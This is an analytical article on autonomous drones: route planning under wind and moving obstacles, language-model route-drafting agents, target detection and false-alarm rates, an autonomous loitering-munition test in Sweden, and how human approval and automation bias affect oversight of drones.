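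The pilot broke the airspace limit to stay within the fuel limit, which was probably the right choice with so many passengers. Planning software also needs its limits ranked, and someone has to do this before the flight. For example, the repair method from Ping and colleagues can extend a deadline but can never allow flight through a no-fly zone. An absolute ban is easier to justify for a small drone than for an airliner, because a drone with nobody aboard can land in a field.

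### When to turn back

Wind can make a flight impossible to complete after it has started. For example, a drone with 1,800 seconds of endurance might fly 10 kilometres out and 10 kilometres back at an airspeed (speed through the air) of 15 m/s. Its speed over the ground is 15 m/s plus any tailwind or minus any headwind.

| Wind | Time out | Time home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 667 s | 667 s | 1,333 s |
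| 5 m/s headwind out, tailwind home | 1,000 s | 500 s | 1,500 s |
| 5 m/s headwind out, then the wind reverses at the turn | 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 2,000 s |

(The calm figures are rounded.) A steady wind doesn't cancel out over a round trip, because the drone spends twice as long in the headwind as in the tailwind. In a steady wind the drone still gets home with 300 seconds to spare. If it flies out into a headwind and the wind then reverses, it reaches the turning point with 800 seconds left and covers only 8 of the 10 kilometres home before running out of power. To cover all 10 it would need a ground speed of 12.5 m/s, which is possible only if the headwind is no more than 2.5 m/s.

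By the time the drone reaches the turning point, then, it may be too late to turn. The planner has to check throughout the outward leg that the drone could still get home in the worst wind it is likely to meet. It may continue only while

time used + (distance home ÷ slowest likely ground speed home) + reserve < endurance

On a straight outward leg, the time used is the distance divided by the outward ground speed. Setting the two sides equal gives the furthest safe turning point:

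distance = (endurance − reserve) ÷ (1 ÷ ground speed out + 1 ÷ slowest likely ground speed home)

At a ground speed of 10 m/s in both directions, the drone must turn back at 9 kilometres, after 900 seconds, if it keeps no reserve. A reserve of 360 seconds, a fifth of its endurance, reduces that distance to 7.2 kilometres. If the forecast makes a wind reversal plausible, the planner should reject the 10-kilometre trip before take-off or find a closer place to land.

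Turning back at half battery can leave a drone unable to get home. Suppose it flies out with a steady 5 m/s tailwind and reaches half battery after 900 seconds, 18 kilometres from home. The return takes 1,800 seconds into the wind, twice the time it has left. To get home, it would have to turn back no later than 600 seconds into the flight, when it is 12 kilometres away.

The drone can estimate the wind around it by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, but it can't measure the wind it will meet later, so the rule still depends on a forecast. "Distance home" also has to mean the length of the actual return route, including detours around hills and closed airspace. The 1,800 seconds hold only at 15 m/s, because a drone that speeds up to counter a headwind drains its battery faster.

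### SANDO's corridor around moving obstacles

A planner may have less than a second to react when a person steps out from behind a wall, compared with seconds or minutes for wind and terrain. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from MIT that guides a drone around moving obstacles in spaces it has no map of. The planner takes its goal as a position, not in words.

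SANDO first builds a map from lidar or depth camera data and labels each small cell free, occupied or unknown. If a cell changes from free to occupied and few of its neighbours belong to fixed objects, SANDO treats it as part of a moving object. It groups these cells into boxes and estimates each box's position and velocity.

Next, an A* search finds a rough path. The search can't pass through fixed obstacles or the current positions of moving ones, but it can pass near them at a price:

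cost of a step = distance + weight × "heat"

Heat is highest beside an obstacle and along a moving obstacle's probable path. With the simulation settings, entering a cell 20 centimetres from a fixed obstacle counts against a route as much as 2.8 metres of extra flight.

SANDO then builds the corridor. It divides the next stretch of flight into short time slices and asks where each obstacle could possibly be by the end of each slice. In each direction, it calculates

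half-width to avoid = half the obstacle's width + top speed × time + error buffer + half the drone's width

In the real flights, the obstacles were about 0.3 metres wide, their assumed top speed was 0.6 m/s, the error buffer was 0.3 metres and half the drone's width was 0.45 metres. With these figures, the drone's centre must be at least 1.02 metres from the obstacle's original centre along at least one axis after 0.2 seconds, and 1.5 metres after a full second. A simpler method would require 1.5 metres for the whole second, which would block gaps that the drone could safely use early on. SANDO also expands the edges of unknown space in the same way, in case something comes out of it.

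Finally, an optimiser fits a smooth path made of several curves, each inside the corridor for its own time slice. Four control points define each curve, and the curve can't leave the shape they enclose. If all four are inside the corridor, the whole curve is too. The path therefore stays inside the corridor even between time steps, which the planner from Ping and colleagues doesn't guarantee.

Every path SANDO plans ends with the drone stopping, but SANDO normally replaces the path long before the drone reaches that point. Planning a new path on the drone's own computer typically takes 18 to 36 milliseconds. If SANDO finds no safe path, the drone continues on the previous one and hovers if it reaches the end.

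### How well SANDO worked

Kondo and colleagues ran simulations in an area 100 by 40 metres, where about 65% of the obstacles moved. The table gives the share of runs in which the drone reached its goal without a collision. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Obstacles | SANDO, given true obstacle positions | Same, but keeping the largest distance throughout | SANDO, using only a simulated onboard camera |
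|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 30% | 40% |

The best of the three rival planners tested in the same scenes managed 80% with 200 obstacles, even though it also received predictions of where the obstacles would go. SANDO's corridor method clearly helps when the drone knows where everything is. The last column is closer to what an operator would get, and late detection was the main cause of collisions there. The simulated camera had a narrow, forward-facing view, so a lidar that covers all directions might do better.

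With 200 obstacles and only the camera, planning further ahead lowered the success rate from 40%, when each plan covered 2 or 3 metres of path, to 10%, when it covered 5 or 6. A longer plan leaves less free space because the region where an obstacle might be grows with time. It also takes longer to compute.

Kondo and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter 18 times, with all the sensing and planning on board. Six flights were among fixed obstacles, at speed limits of up to 6 m/s. Twelve were among moving obstacles, usually foam shapes on wheeled platforms and in one flight a person walking. No flight ended in a collision, which is encouraging, but a drone that crashed on one flight in five would still have about a 7% chance of completing the twelve flights among moving obstacles without a crash.

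The paper includes a mathematical proof that SANDO's path avoids collisions, which rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| No obstacle exceeds a stated top speed | The flights assumed 0.6 m/s, but people often walk at about 1.4 m/s |
| Errors in an obstacle's estimated position stay within the buffer | The buffer was 0.3 metres; the average error was about 0.3 metres, and 0.43 for the walking person |
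| The software never underestimates an obstacle's size | A sensor that sees only one end of a long object may miss its length |
| The drone follows its path exactly | Typical deviations were between 0.21 and 0.57 metres |
| Any obstacle that the software isn't tracking is wholly in unseen space | A parked car is already on the map as a fixed object when it starts to move |

At least two of the assumptions therefore failed on the real drone, and Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold there. In one flight, the software began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach. For the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, and the drone kept following earlier plans. According to the estimated positions, the drone touched the obstacle. It didn't, so the estimates must have been wrong, and luckily they placed the two too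 close together rather than too far apart.

The proof also covers only the current plan. It doesn't show that another safe path will exist when this one ends, and something could hit the drone while it hovers. Kardoudi (2026), in *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones*, overstates the result by describing the system as "guaranteeing collision avoidance". The real flights with moving obstacles were in spaces no larger than 8 by 20 metres, and Kondo and colleagues list larger outdoor areas as future work.

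An operator could raise the assumed top speed to 1.4 m/s to cover people walking normally. This would increase the distance to keep after one second from 1.5 to 2.3 metres, and in a crowded place the drone might find no path at all. SANDO also doesn't consider energy use when planning. It looks for short paths away from obstacles and then smooths them. With 200 obstacles whose true positions were known, it flew an average of 118 metres to reach a goal 105 metres away. Separate software has to apply the turn-back rule and allow for such detours.

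### Rerouting a helicopter around closed airspace

Airbus is developing the MQ-72C Lakota Connector, an uncrewed version of the UH-72 Lakota helicopter, to carry cargo for the US Marine Corps. Defense Daily's *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army* reports that the company also demonstrated it to the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama, in early October 2026. *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes five flights, during which the helicopter rerouted around newly restricted airspace. A safety pilot was aboard but never took over.

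A human operator gives the helicopter a flight plan, rather than a goal in ordinary language, and the software adapts the plan. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus, Team Lakota Connector Partners Demonstrate Second Autonomous Flight Test* (2025) reports that the helicopter flew between waypoints in an early test in September 2025. The magazine's *Airbus and Lakota Connector Partners Successfully Execute Fourth Autonomous Flight Test* reports that in a later test the helicopter checked a landing zone for obstacles and could divert to another site if it found any.

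People write the MQ-72C's first plan, but the helicopter has onboard autonomy because it can change its route in the air. Closed airspace is one of the easier changes to handle, because a closure normally comes as a shape with a floor, a ceiling and a start time, and software can test a route against it exactly. The new route's other effects are harder to handle, because a detour uses fuel, may cross higher ground and may take the helicopter over a town that the original route avoided. To judge a reroute, a reviewer needs to know whether the software rechecked all the limits or only the new one, and whether a person had to accept the result.

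Five flights without an intervention are a good sign, but we can learn little from them about rare failures. Airbus is still testing with people aboard. According to UA.News' *Airbus begins autonomous H145 tests in Germany*, Airbus began a further series on 30 November 2026 with an H145, a closely related helicopter. A safety pilot and a flight test engineer on board check, among other things, how it detects and avoids obstacles.

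### Language-model agents that draft routes

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, has given language models a larger part in choosing the route. Its ASCEND project turns a written request into a flight path before take-off. It began as a search-and-rescue planner meant to follow regional regulations, and its designers wanted to spare experts from planning hundreds or thousands of flights by hand.

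ASCEND divides the work among three agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps and use other software. A manager agent assigns the work and announces when it is complete. A researcher agent looks up facts such as weather and no-fly zones in a store of documents and data, because a language model's training data can't include this morning's weather or a closure issued an hour ago. A mission-planner agent then writes the route.

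In the test the Laboratory describes, the request was to fly from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, follow the river for seven miles (about 11 kilometres) and return. The agents found the most direct route that avoided the no-fly zones and stayed within the altitude limits, and drew it on a map. The Laboratory gives no success rate over repeated attempts and doesn't report that an aircraft flew the route. Daniel Stabile, who worked on the project, says he couldn't get a small, cheap model to plan missions at all and had to switch to a larger, slower one.

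The river is a demanding choice because it forms the border with Mexico below El Paso. A caption describes a route that had to stay inside the United States and a set distance from civilian airports, so an error of a few dozen metres could matter a great deal. Language models are good at working out which rules apply to a request, but conventional software is much better at checking whether a route stays on one side of a border. The Laboratory does not mention a separate constraint checker. An operator could easily add one, and a person would have time to inspect the route, because ASCEND finishes it before take-off. In October 2025 the team moved its work to GUSTAVE, a programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors to generate new aircraft routes with similar agents.

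Of the systems in this section that can plan or change a route, only ASCEND clearly takes its goal in words, and it plans before the flight. SANDO and the MQ-72C can change course in the air, but they are given a position to fly to or a flight plan. A designer could have a language model choose the position and SANDO fly the drone there. SANDO could not detect an error in the chosen position, so the drone might avoid every obstacle and still reach the wrong car.

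## Finding and choosing the target

Once the drone has reached the car park safely, it still has to find the right person. Its software must detect objects in the camera images, match them to the description, estimate their positions and rank the candidates.

### Fly4Future's search for a red jacket

Fly4Future, a spin-off from the Czech Technical University in Prague, has built a prototype drone that takes instructions in ordinary spoken or typed sentences. Lupa.cz, a Czech technology news site, watched it search an industrial site in Kladno for a mannequin that stood in for an injured person. The drone had no coordinates to fly to, and concrete blocks hid the mannequin from view. It paused, tried one direction, sped up, stopped to look at the mannequin and descended to it in less than a minute.

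The drone carries four cameras, a lidar and five computers. As it flies, its software detects buildings, people, vehicles and other objects and adds them to a three-dimensional map. On top of the map it builds a graph, in which objects are points and relations between them are links. One link might record that a bicycle is in front of a house, and another that somebody is standing at the window. The software can then search the graph for a combination of objects and relations that fits the instruction.

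If a user asks for the person in the red jacket near the car, the drone first looks for cars in the car park and on the roads, then searches around them. If it doesn't find the person there, it moves on to less likely places.

The demonstration was easier than that example. The drone only had to find the mannequin in the red jacket, so it didn't have to work out which car the user meant or how close counts as "near". The jacket also helped, as Lupa.cz points out, because red stands out against rubble. Carnegie Mellon University has a similar video, in which its SteelEagle drone system finds and chases a person in a red coat. Finding someone in a grey coat, covered in dust, would be a much harder test and a more realistic one after an earthquake.

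The mannequin also kept still. Treating it as a person was reasonable for a rescue demonstration, but software that does so may also treat a mannequin in a shop window as a person. Lupa.cz describes a single flight and gives no success rate. Martin Saska, a roboticist who works on the drone, says that its processing sometimes takes too long and that the operator must be able to stop the drone at any time.

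### Matching words to objects

A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images. For each camera frame it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors, including the one in PEACE, recognise only a fixed set of classes.

To match a description in free wording, developers often add a second network trained on pictures with captions. It turns part of the image into one list of numbers, a, and the phrase into another, b. The software treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

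similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and one near 0 means the picture and the phrase have little in common. Somebody has to choose the score above which the software reports a match.

Networks of this kind are better at recognising the things in a picture than at recognising how those things relate. The description "a person in a red jacket near a blue car" may score almost as highly on a picture of a person in a blue jacket near a red car as on a picture that fits it. A graph like Fly4Future's should reduce this problem, because it can attach the colour to a particular person and calculate distances from the map.

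That calculation depends on accurate positions. If the drone's heading estimate is wrong by 2 degrees, an object 60 metres away appears about 2 metres to one side of its true place. When the drone sees the person and the car together, both shift the same way and the distance between them hardly changes. But if it mapped the car earlier, from the opposite side, the two errors can add up, and a person standing 5 metres from the car may appear anywhere from 1 to 9 metres away. Averaging many sightings reduces random errors, but not the error from a compass that is always wrong in the same direction.

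### Deciding where to look first

A drone can't search everywhere at once, so its software has to rank the places to search before it can rank the people it finds. A simple rule is to go where the chance of finding the person per minute of searching is highest. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the drone has an 80% chance of spotting a person who is in the place it searches. Fly4Future's software may work differently.

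| Place | Time to search | Chance at the start | After finding nobody near the cars | After finding nobody on the footpath either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the cars | 4 min | 60% | 23% | 33% |
| Footpath | 2 min | 20% | 38% | 11% |
| Woodland | 10 min | 20% | 38% | 56% |

The drone starts with the cars, where each minute of searching adds an average of 12 percentage points to its chance of finding the person (60% × 80% ÷ 4). If it finds nobody, the chance that the person is there falls to 23%, not zero, because the drone may have missed them. It searches the footpath next. The woodland is then the most likely place, but it takes so long to search that the drone should first check around the cars again, preferably from another angle. Software that treated every searched place as empty would never go back to look for somebody lying behind a concrete block.

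Ranking the candidates always puts one at the top, even if the missing person has already gone home. The software therefore also needs a minimum score, and it must be able to report that it found nobody when no candidate reaches that score.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that classifies nearly every object correctly can still raise mostly false alarms when the objects it is looking for are rare. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, and 10 are the kind it is looking for. The detector catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly reports 2% of the other 990. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

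The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of objects that are of the right kind, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The answer depends heavily on p, which is a fact about the place and not about the detector.

| Objects of the right kind among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
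|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |

A search for one missing person resembles the last row. A developer who tests the detector on pictures in which one object in ten is a person will see results like those in the first row, and could easily overstate how well it will work in such a search.

The false-alarm rate in the middle row would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one object in 2,000, for 95% of the alarms to be correct. An easier remedy is to fly closer and look again. If the second look were independent and had the same error rates, about 9 true alarms and 0.4 false ones would remain, so 96% would be correct. In practice the looks aren't independent, because a red tarpaulin that resembles a jacket from 50 metres may well resemble one from 30. If the second look repeats half the false alarms, fewer than half of the remaining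 alarms are correct.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. A rescue team is willing to check twenty tarpaulins to find one person, so it should set a low detection threshold and accept the false alarms. With an armed drone, each false alarm could lead to an attack on the wrong object.

### What a confidence score leaves out

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems in which a quadcopter approaches a military vehicle. The screen shows the type of vehicle and an identification probability of 89%.

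A score of 89% for a vehicle type means an 11% chance of error only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 89% of all objects with that score really are vehicles of that type. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially with images unlike those in their training data.

Even a calibrated score can mislead in a new place. Suppose that developers calibrated it on a test set in which half the objects were military vehicles of this type. A score of 89% then means odds of about 8 to 1. If the drone flies somewhere with only 10 such vehicles among 1,000 objects, the starting odds are 10 to 990, and the same picture gives

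(10 ÷ 990) × (0.89 ÷ 0.11) ≈ 0.08

or a probability of about 8%. The screen would still show 89%.

Weather and scenery also make image recognition less reliable. Fortune (2022) reported that it did far less well in rain, snow and strong contrasts of light and shadow than in some laboratory tests. Detectors have improved since, but the problem remains. Scaleout acknowledges in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a post about its own drone, that heavy fog challenged its detection models, and that camouflage or new types of object will degrade them over time. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city.

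His company, Scaleout, responds by continually retraining its models. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), Hellander warns that models without updates risk losing their relevance when people need them most. Scaleout uses federated learning, in which computers at different sites each train on their own images and share only the changes to the model. According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, it is also working with the company AI Verse on synthetic training data, which can supply views that nobody has filmed. But error rates measured before retraining may no longer apply afterwards. Hellander seems to accept this. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he says that a person labels the new images and an operator approves each update after a benchmark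 test, and that uncontrolled retraining during a mission would be hard to assure.

An opponent can deliberately cause a detector to make errors. Inflatable decoy vehicles can fool both people and software. Other tricks fool only software. Fortune describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered the pattern of a turtle's image, and an AI system identified the turtle as a rifle. Testing a detector on ordinary vehicles in ordinary paint shows little about how it will handle either kind of trick, because an opponent will look for whatever the detector gets wrong.

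Finally, some facts aren't in the picture, and a better detector couldn't supply them, though it would help with fog. A camera can show a person lying on the ground, but not whether they are injured or asleep, or whether a person in a red jacket is the one whose family reported them missing. Raised arms may mean surrender or a call for help, and a wounded soldier may be trying to surrender but be unable to raise their arms. A vehicle correctly recognised as a truck may be carrying soldiers or refugees. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the difference often depends on what people are doing and why.

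### The Scaleout and BAE Systems Bofors test

In January 2026, a drone running Scaleout's software chose a vehicle on a snowy test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. Nordic Defence Sector describes ALMA as a concept that Bofors is developing with several start-ups.

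Some headlines misleadingly call it a NATO drone. NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, supports Scaleout, but Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports funding of only 100,000 euros and no NATO order for the weapon.

People set up the mission in advance, and the software chose among the vehicles it found. As far as the published accounts show, the drone wasn't given its task in ordinary language.

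| Decision in the January test | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| The mission and its limits | People, beforehand |
| Which kinds of object mattered most | People, beforehand |
| When to start | A person, by pressing a button |
| Which objects were potential threats, and where they were | Software on the drone |
| Which vehicle to attack | Software on the drone, from the priorities it had been given |
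| Flying to the vehicle and dropping the explosive | Software on the drone |
| Whether to stop | A standby pilot, who could have intervened but didn't |

The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. According to Tom's Hardware, it searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320. *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, likewise reports that the software followed preset priorities and attacked without a direct command from the operator. According to the headline of TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone also relied on a map drawn by people, but the article doesn't explain what the map showed.

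So people chose the categories and the software chose the individual vehicle. The Harpy works in much the same way, but the radar signals it homes in on are easier to define than the appearance of a vehicle in snow.

The evidence is thin. Neither Scaleout nor the press reports say how many times the drone attempted the mission, how often the detector missed a vehicle or raised a false alarm, or whether there were any decoys or civilian vehicles on the range. One success is consistent with a drone that works 95% of the time or one that works half the time. TechRadar noticed that Bofors' press release about the event doesn't mention the strike. The press reports also provide little independent confirmation, because Pixel Magazine, Tom's Hardware and РБК-Україна all cite the same article in Ars Technica, an American technology publication.

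### Did the drone have a radio link?

The drone most likely had a working radio link during the test, but its selection software didn't use it. That would fit both TechRadar's report of "a continuous connection throughout the exercise" and Tom's Hardware's statement that the mission finished "without needing communication". TecnoAndroid reports that the operator could have intervened, and a standby pilot needs a radio link to take over. On its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout claims only that the drone didn't rely on outside processing or continuous radio links to adjust its flight path.

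Hellander told TechRadar that the perception software ran on board "without connectivity" in the public demonstration with Bofors. He was referring to where the computing took place, and nobody reports that the organisers jammed or cut the link during the flight. The test is therefore evidence that the software can choose a vehicle without outside help, but it doesn't show whether the whole aircraft can cope with jamming.

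In June 2026, Scaleout described a demonstration with the Swedish Air Force in which it deliberately cut a connection. Tom's Hardware reports that a computer kept analysing images while offline and sent its results when the connection returned. The computer was in a laboratory in Uppsala, so the demonstration tested the software's record-keeping but showed hardly anything about how it would work on a drone in flight.

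It is also unclear whether Scaleout's post of 16 February describes the January strike. Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate. The post lists different vehicles, none of them an engineering vehicle, and mentions neither ALMA nor Bofors. But it describes a "strike demonstration" at Karlskoga in winter, at −18 °C, and Hellander gives the same temperature for the public demonstration with Bofors. The post probably comes from the same event, or from the same few weeks of flying there, but it may describe another flight, so its speed and accuracy figures can't safely be attributed to the January strike.

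The post also needs to be read with some care, because it opens with a drone "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

### For and against choosing on board

The best argument for onboard selection is that it still works when the radio is jammed. If a drone has to send video to a person and wait for an answer, an opponent can defeat it by blocking the radio, but a drone that recognises its target by itself can carry on. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so TechRadar goes too far in calling such a drone "essentially immune to jamming". Scaleout's drone apparently used satellite navigation, since the company's February post lists GPS drift among the sources of error.

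The argument also applies to rescue. Fly4Future wants its drone to search caves and other places that radio signals don't reach, where it would be useless if it needed a person to interpret every image. Onboard processing is also faster because the drone doesn't have to transmit the images first.

However, a drone without a link has only its sensor data and the information people gave it before the link failed. An ambulance may have stopped beside the vehicle since then, or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire. Hellander, who sells this kind of software, concedes to TechRadar that targeting from "a partial or stale picture is risky". Pixel Magazine raises the concern that faster decisions leave less time to check whether a few pixels show a tank, an ambulance or a tractor, even when a person is involved. Small Wars Journal raises the question of who is responsible if a machine selects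 and kills somebody without human confirmation. It reports that Ukraine, which has as much reason as anyone to fear jamming, prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, although the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants that rule changed.

One person can also manage several drones without software choosing the targets. In the same month as the Swedish test, one operator in Florida guided three armed drones against three separate targets at once, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which draws on the manufacturer's press release. That arrangement depends more on the radio link, so the argument about jamming still applies.

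Jamming is a strong argument for letting a drone detect objects and navigate on its own, but a much weaker one for letting it decide to attack. Hellander himself distinguishes operating without a connection from operating without human authority, and calls the second a "policy, legal and ethical decision". A drone that loses its link can still recognise vehicles, record their positions and find its way home without permission to attack them.

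## Human approval, supervision and lost radio links

A person can refuse permission for other steps besides an attack. The software may have misread the goal, planned a bad route, changed a good one or picked the wrong object, or it may be about to do something irreversible. An operator has to decide which steps need a person's approval, what that person should see, and what the drone may do when nobody can answer.

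### Where a person can step in

| Decision | What the person needs to see | Time they usually have |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreted goal | The software's own restatement, including anything it assumed | As long as they like, before take-off |
| The plan | The route on a map, its tightest margins and its if-then rules | Minutes, before take-off |
| A change of plan | The old and new routes together, the reason for the change, and the limits that the software rechecked | Seconds, or minutes if the drone can hold |
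| The chosen target | A current picture, its surroundings, the next-best candidates and the age of the image | Seconds, if anything is moving |
| An irreversible act | A live view of the place it will affect, and the last moment to cancel | Often a few seconds |

A restatement of the goal is useful only if it shows the details the software added. For "find the person in the red jacket near the car", the restatement might be "search for one person in a red top within 10 metres of any parked car". The user can then object that they meant a particular car. If the screen just repeats the original sentence, the user will probably agree with it without learning how the software interpreted it.

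Few people can spot an error in a list of coordinates. A route is easier to check on a map that marks the riskiest points, such as where it passes 40 metres from a school or where the drone will land with 12% of its battery left.

Changes of plan are the hardest to handle. A drone that needs approval for every change will keep stopping to ask, but without further approvals, the original one soon covers very little of what the drone does. One compromise is to approve a range of changes before take-off. The drone might be allowed to search the areas in a different order and make detours of up to 300 metres, but have to ask before it enters a new area or uses its battery reserve. A constraint checker can enforce rules like these because they are measurable.

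A person's approval of a target may cover several aircraft at once. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports a claim by Rostec, a Russian state arms company, that one operator controlled ten loitering munitions in a test. One drone found the target and sent its coordinates to the others, and all ten attacked together after the operator confirmed the target. The operator makes one decision instead of ten, but a single mistake sends all ten munitions to the wrong place.

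Approving a target also shouldn't count as approving the action. A rescue team may correctly identify an injured climber, but another climber may walk under the drone before it drops the medical kit. A person should decide separately, and as late as possible, whether the drone may drop a load, release a weapon or land somewhere it can't take off from again.

Under human approval, the drone waits for the operator to agree before it acts, whereas under human supervision it acts unless the operator stops it. A distracted operator therefore delays the mission in the first case and lets a mistake through in the second.

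### Twenty seconds, and ten drones

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s towards a place where it will drop a load, and it asks for approval with 400 metres to go. If it has to stop short when the answer is no, and it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs the last 40 metres for braking and will reach that point in 18 seconds. A one-second delay on the video and another on the reply leave the operator 16 seconds to notice the request, understand the picture and answer.

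If the decision takes 30 seconds, the operator can't make it in time even with nothing else to do. The drone would have to request approval from about 680 metres away, slow down, or wait. A multirotor can wait by hovering and a winged drone by circling, though both use battery power.

More drones make the wait longer. If each needs one 30-second decision every five minutes, ten of them need 300 seconds of decisions every 300 seconds, which is all of one operator's time. Well before that point, requests start to queue. If they arrive at random and every decision takes exactly 30 seconds,

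average wait = (share of time busy × 30 seconds) ÷ (2 × (1 − share of time busy))

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait in the queue | Average time until an answer | Distance flown meanwhile at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 s | 45 s | 900 m |
| 8 | 80% | 60 s | 90 s | 1,800 m |
| 9 | 90% | 135 s | 165 s | 3,300 m |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

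Even five drones are too many if each has only 20 seconds. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because real requests tend to come in bunches. If the wind changes and eight drones request new routes at once, the last one waits four minutes for an answer.

A manager can spread the operator's work over time. LB.ua's *Міноборони: Україна масштабує технологію групового керування дронами* (2026) describes a Ukrainian system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software computes routes for a group of drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones take off one after another. The operator sees them all in one interface, can switch between them with a click and can fly each by hand in the last stage. The interval between launches should be at least as long as this manual stage, so that the drones also arrive one at a time and the operator never has to land two at once.

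According to Ukraine's defence ministry, one unit doubled the cargo it delivered in a month with this system. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator handled or whether the unit also had more aircraft. The unit belongs to the Da Vinci Wolves battalion. In 2025, one of the battalion's officers, Oleksandr Yabchanka, said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* that each ground robot still needed a crew, and that "we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." Both statements can be true, because software can let the same number of people deliver more.

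### The Ukrainian vehicle that needed help for 1.4 km

Ukraine's "Lava" regiment says its autonomous ground vehicle carried supplies along a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions and drove 93% of it without operator control (Censor.NET, *93% of route without operator*). An operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres.

Another vehicle had already travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to make a three-dimensional model. The supply vehicle followed this model, using cameras to recognise the road and obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and set speeds for individual sections. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-vehicle battalion, describes the operator's role as changing from driver to dispatcher, and wants one dispatcher to manage several vehicles.

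UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which retells another outlet's story, reports that the vehicle travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention". A planner who read only that version would badly underestimate the staff required.

One dispatcher could look after fourteen vehicles (100% divided by 7%) only if the vehicles took turns to need help. Suppose each vehicle needs a driver 7% of the time, independently of the others. With five vehicles, at least two would need a driver at once about 4% of the time, and with ten, about 15%. The regiment measured distance rather than time, and the difficult stretch may well have been slow, so the true figures could be higher. Vehicles on the same road would also tend to get stuck in the same places.

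A ground vehicle can normally stop and wait, although waiting on an open road near the front is dangerous. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. The regiment hasn't explained why the operator took over, and we would learn more about safety from the reason than from the percentage. If the vehicle alerted the operator, it could detect when it needed help. But if the operator had to notice the problem first, the vehicle depended on somebody watching it all the time.

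### Approving whatever the software suggests

Even with plenty of time, a person may approve nearly everything a drone proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. This tendency is partly reasonable, since nobody can recheck every output of a system that is usually right.

The best-documented military cases involve Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

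The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and got none. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry found that they had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

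Over-trust was only one of several causes. The inquiry also blamed the broad criteria Patriot used to recognise such missiles, and thought the Tornado's identification equipment was probably faulty. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of nearby air traffic, and even a more skeptical crew would have had little to check the symbol against.

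A task force of the US Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in 2005. It described Patriot as operating largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, and judged this poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. When friendly aircraft so greatly outnumber threats, even a very low error rate can lead to deaths. Most alarms in a search for one missing person are false for the same reason.

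The F/A-18 case shows how an operator can start an attack without meaning to. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case an approaching missile was real. The officer meant this only as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without further permission once the launchers were ready.

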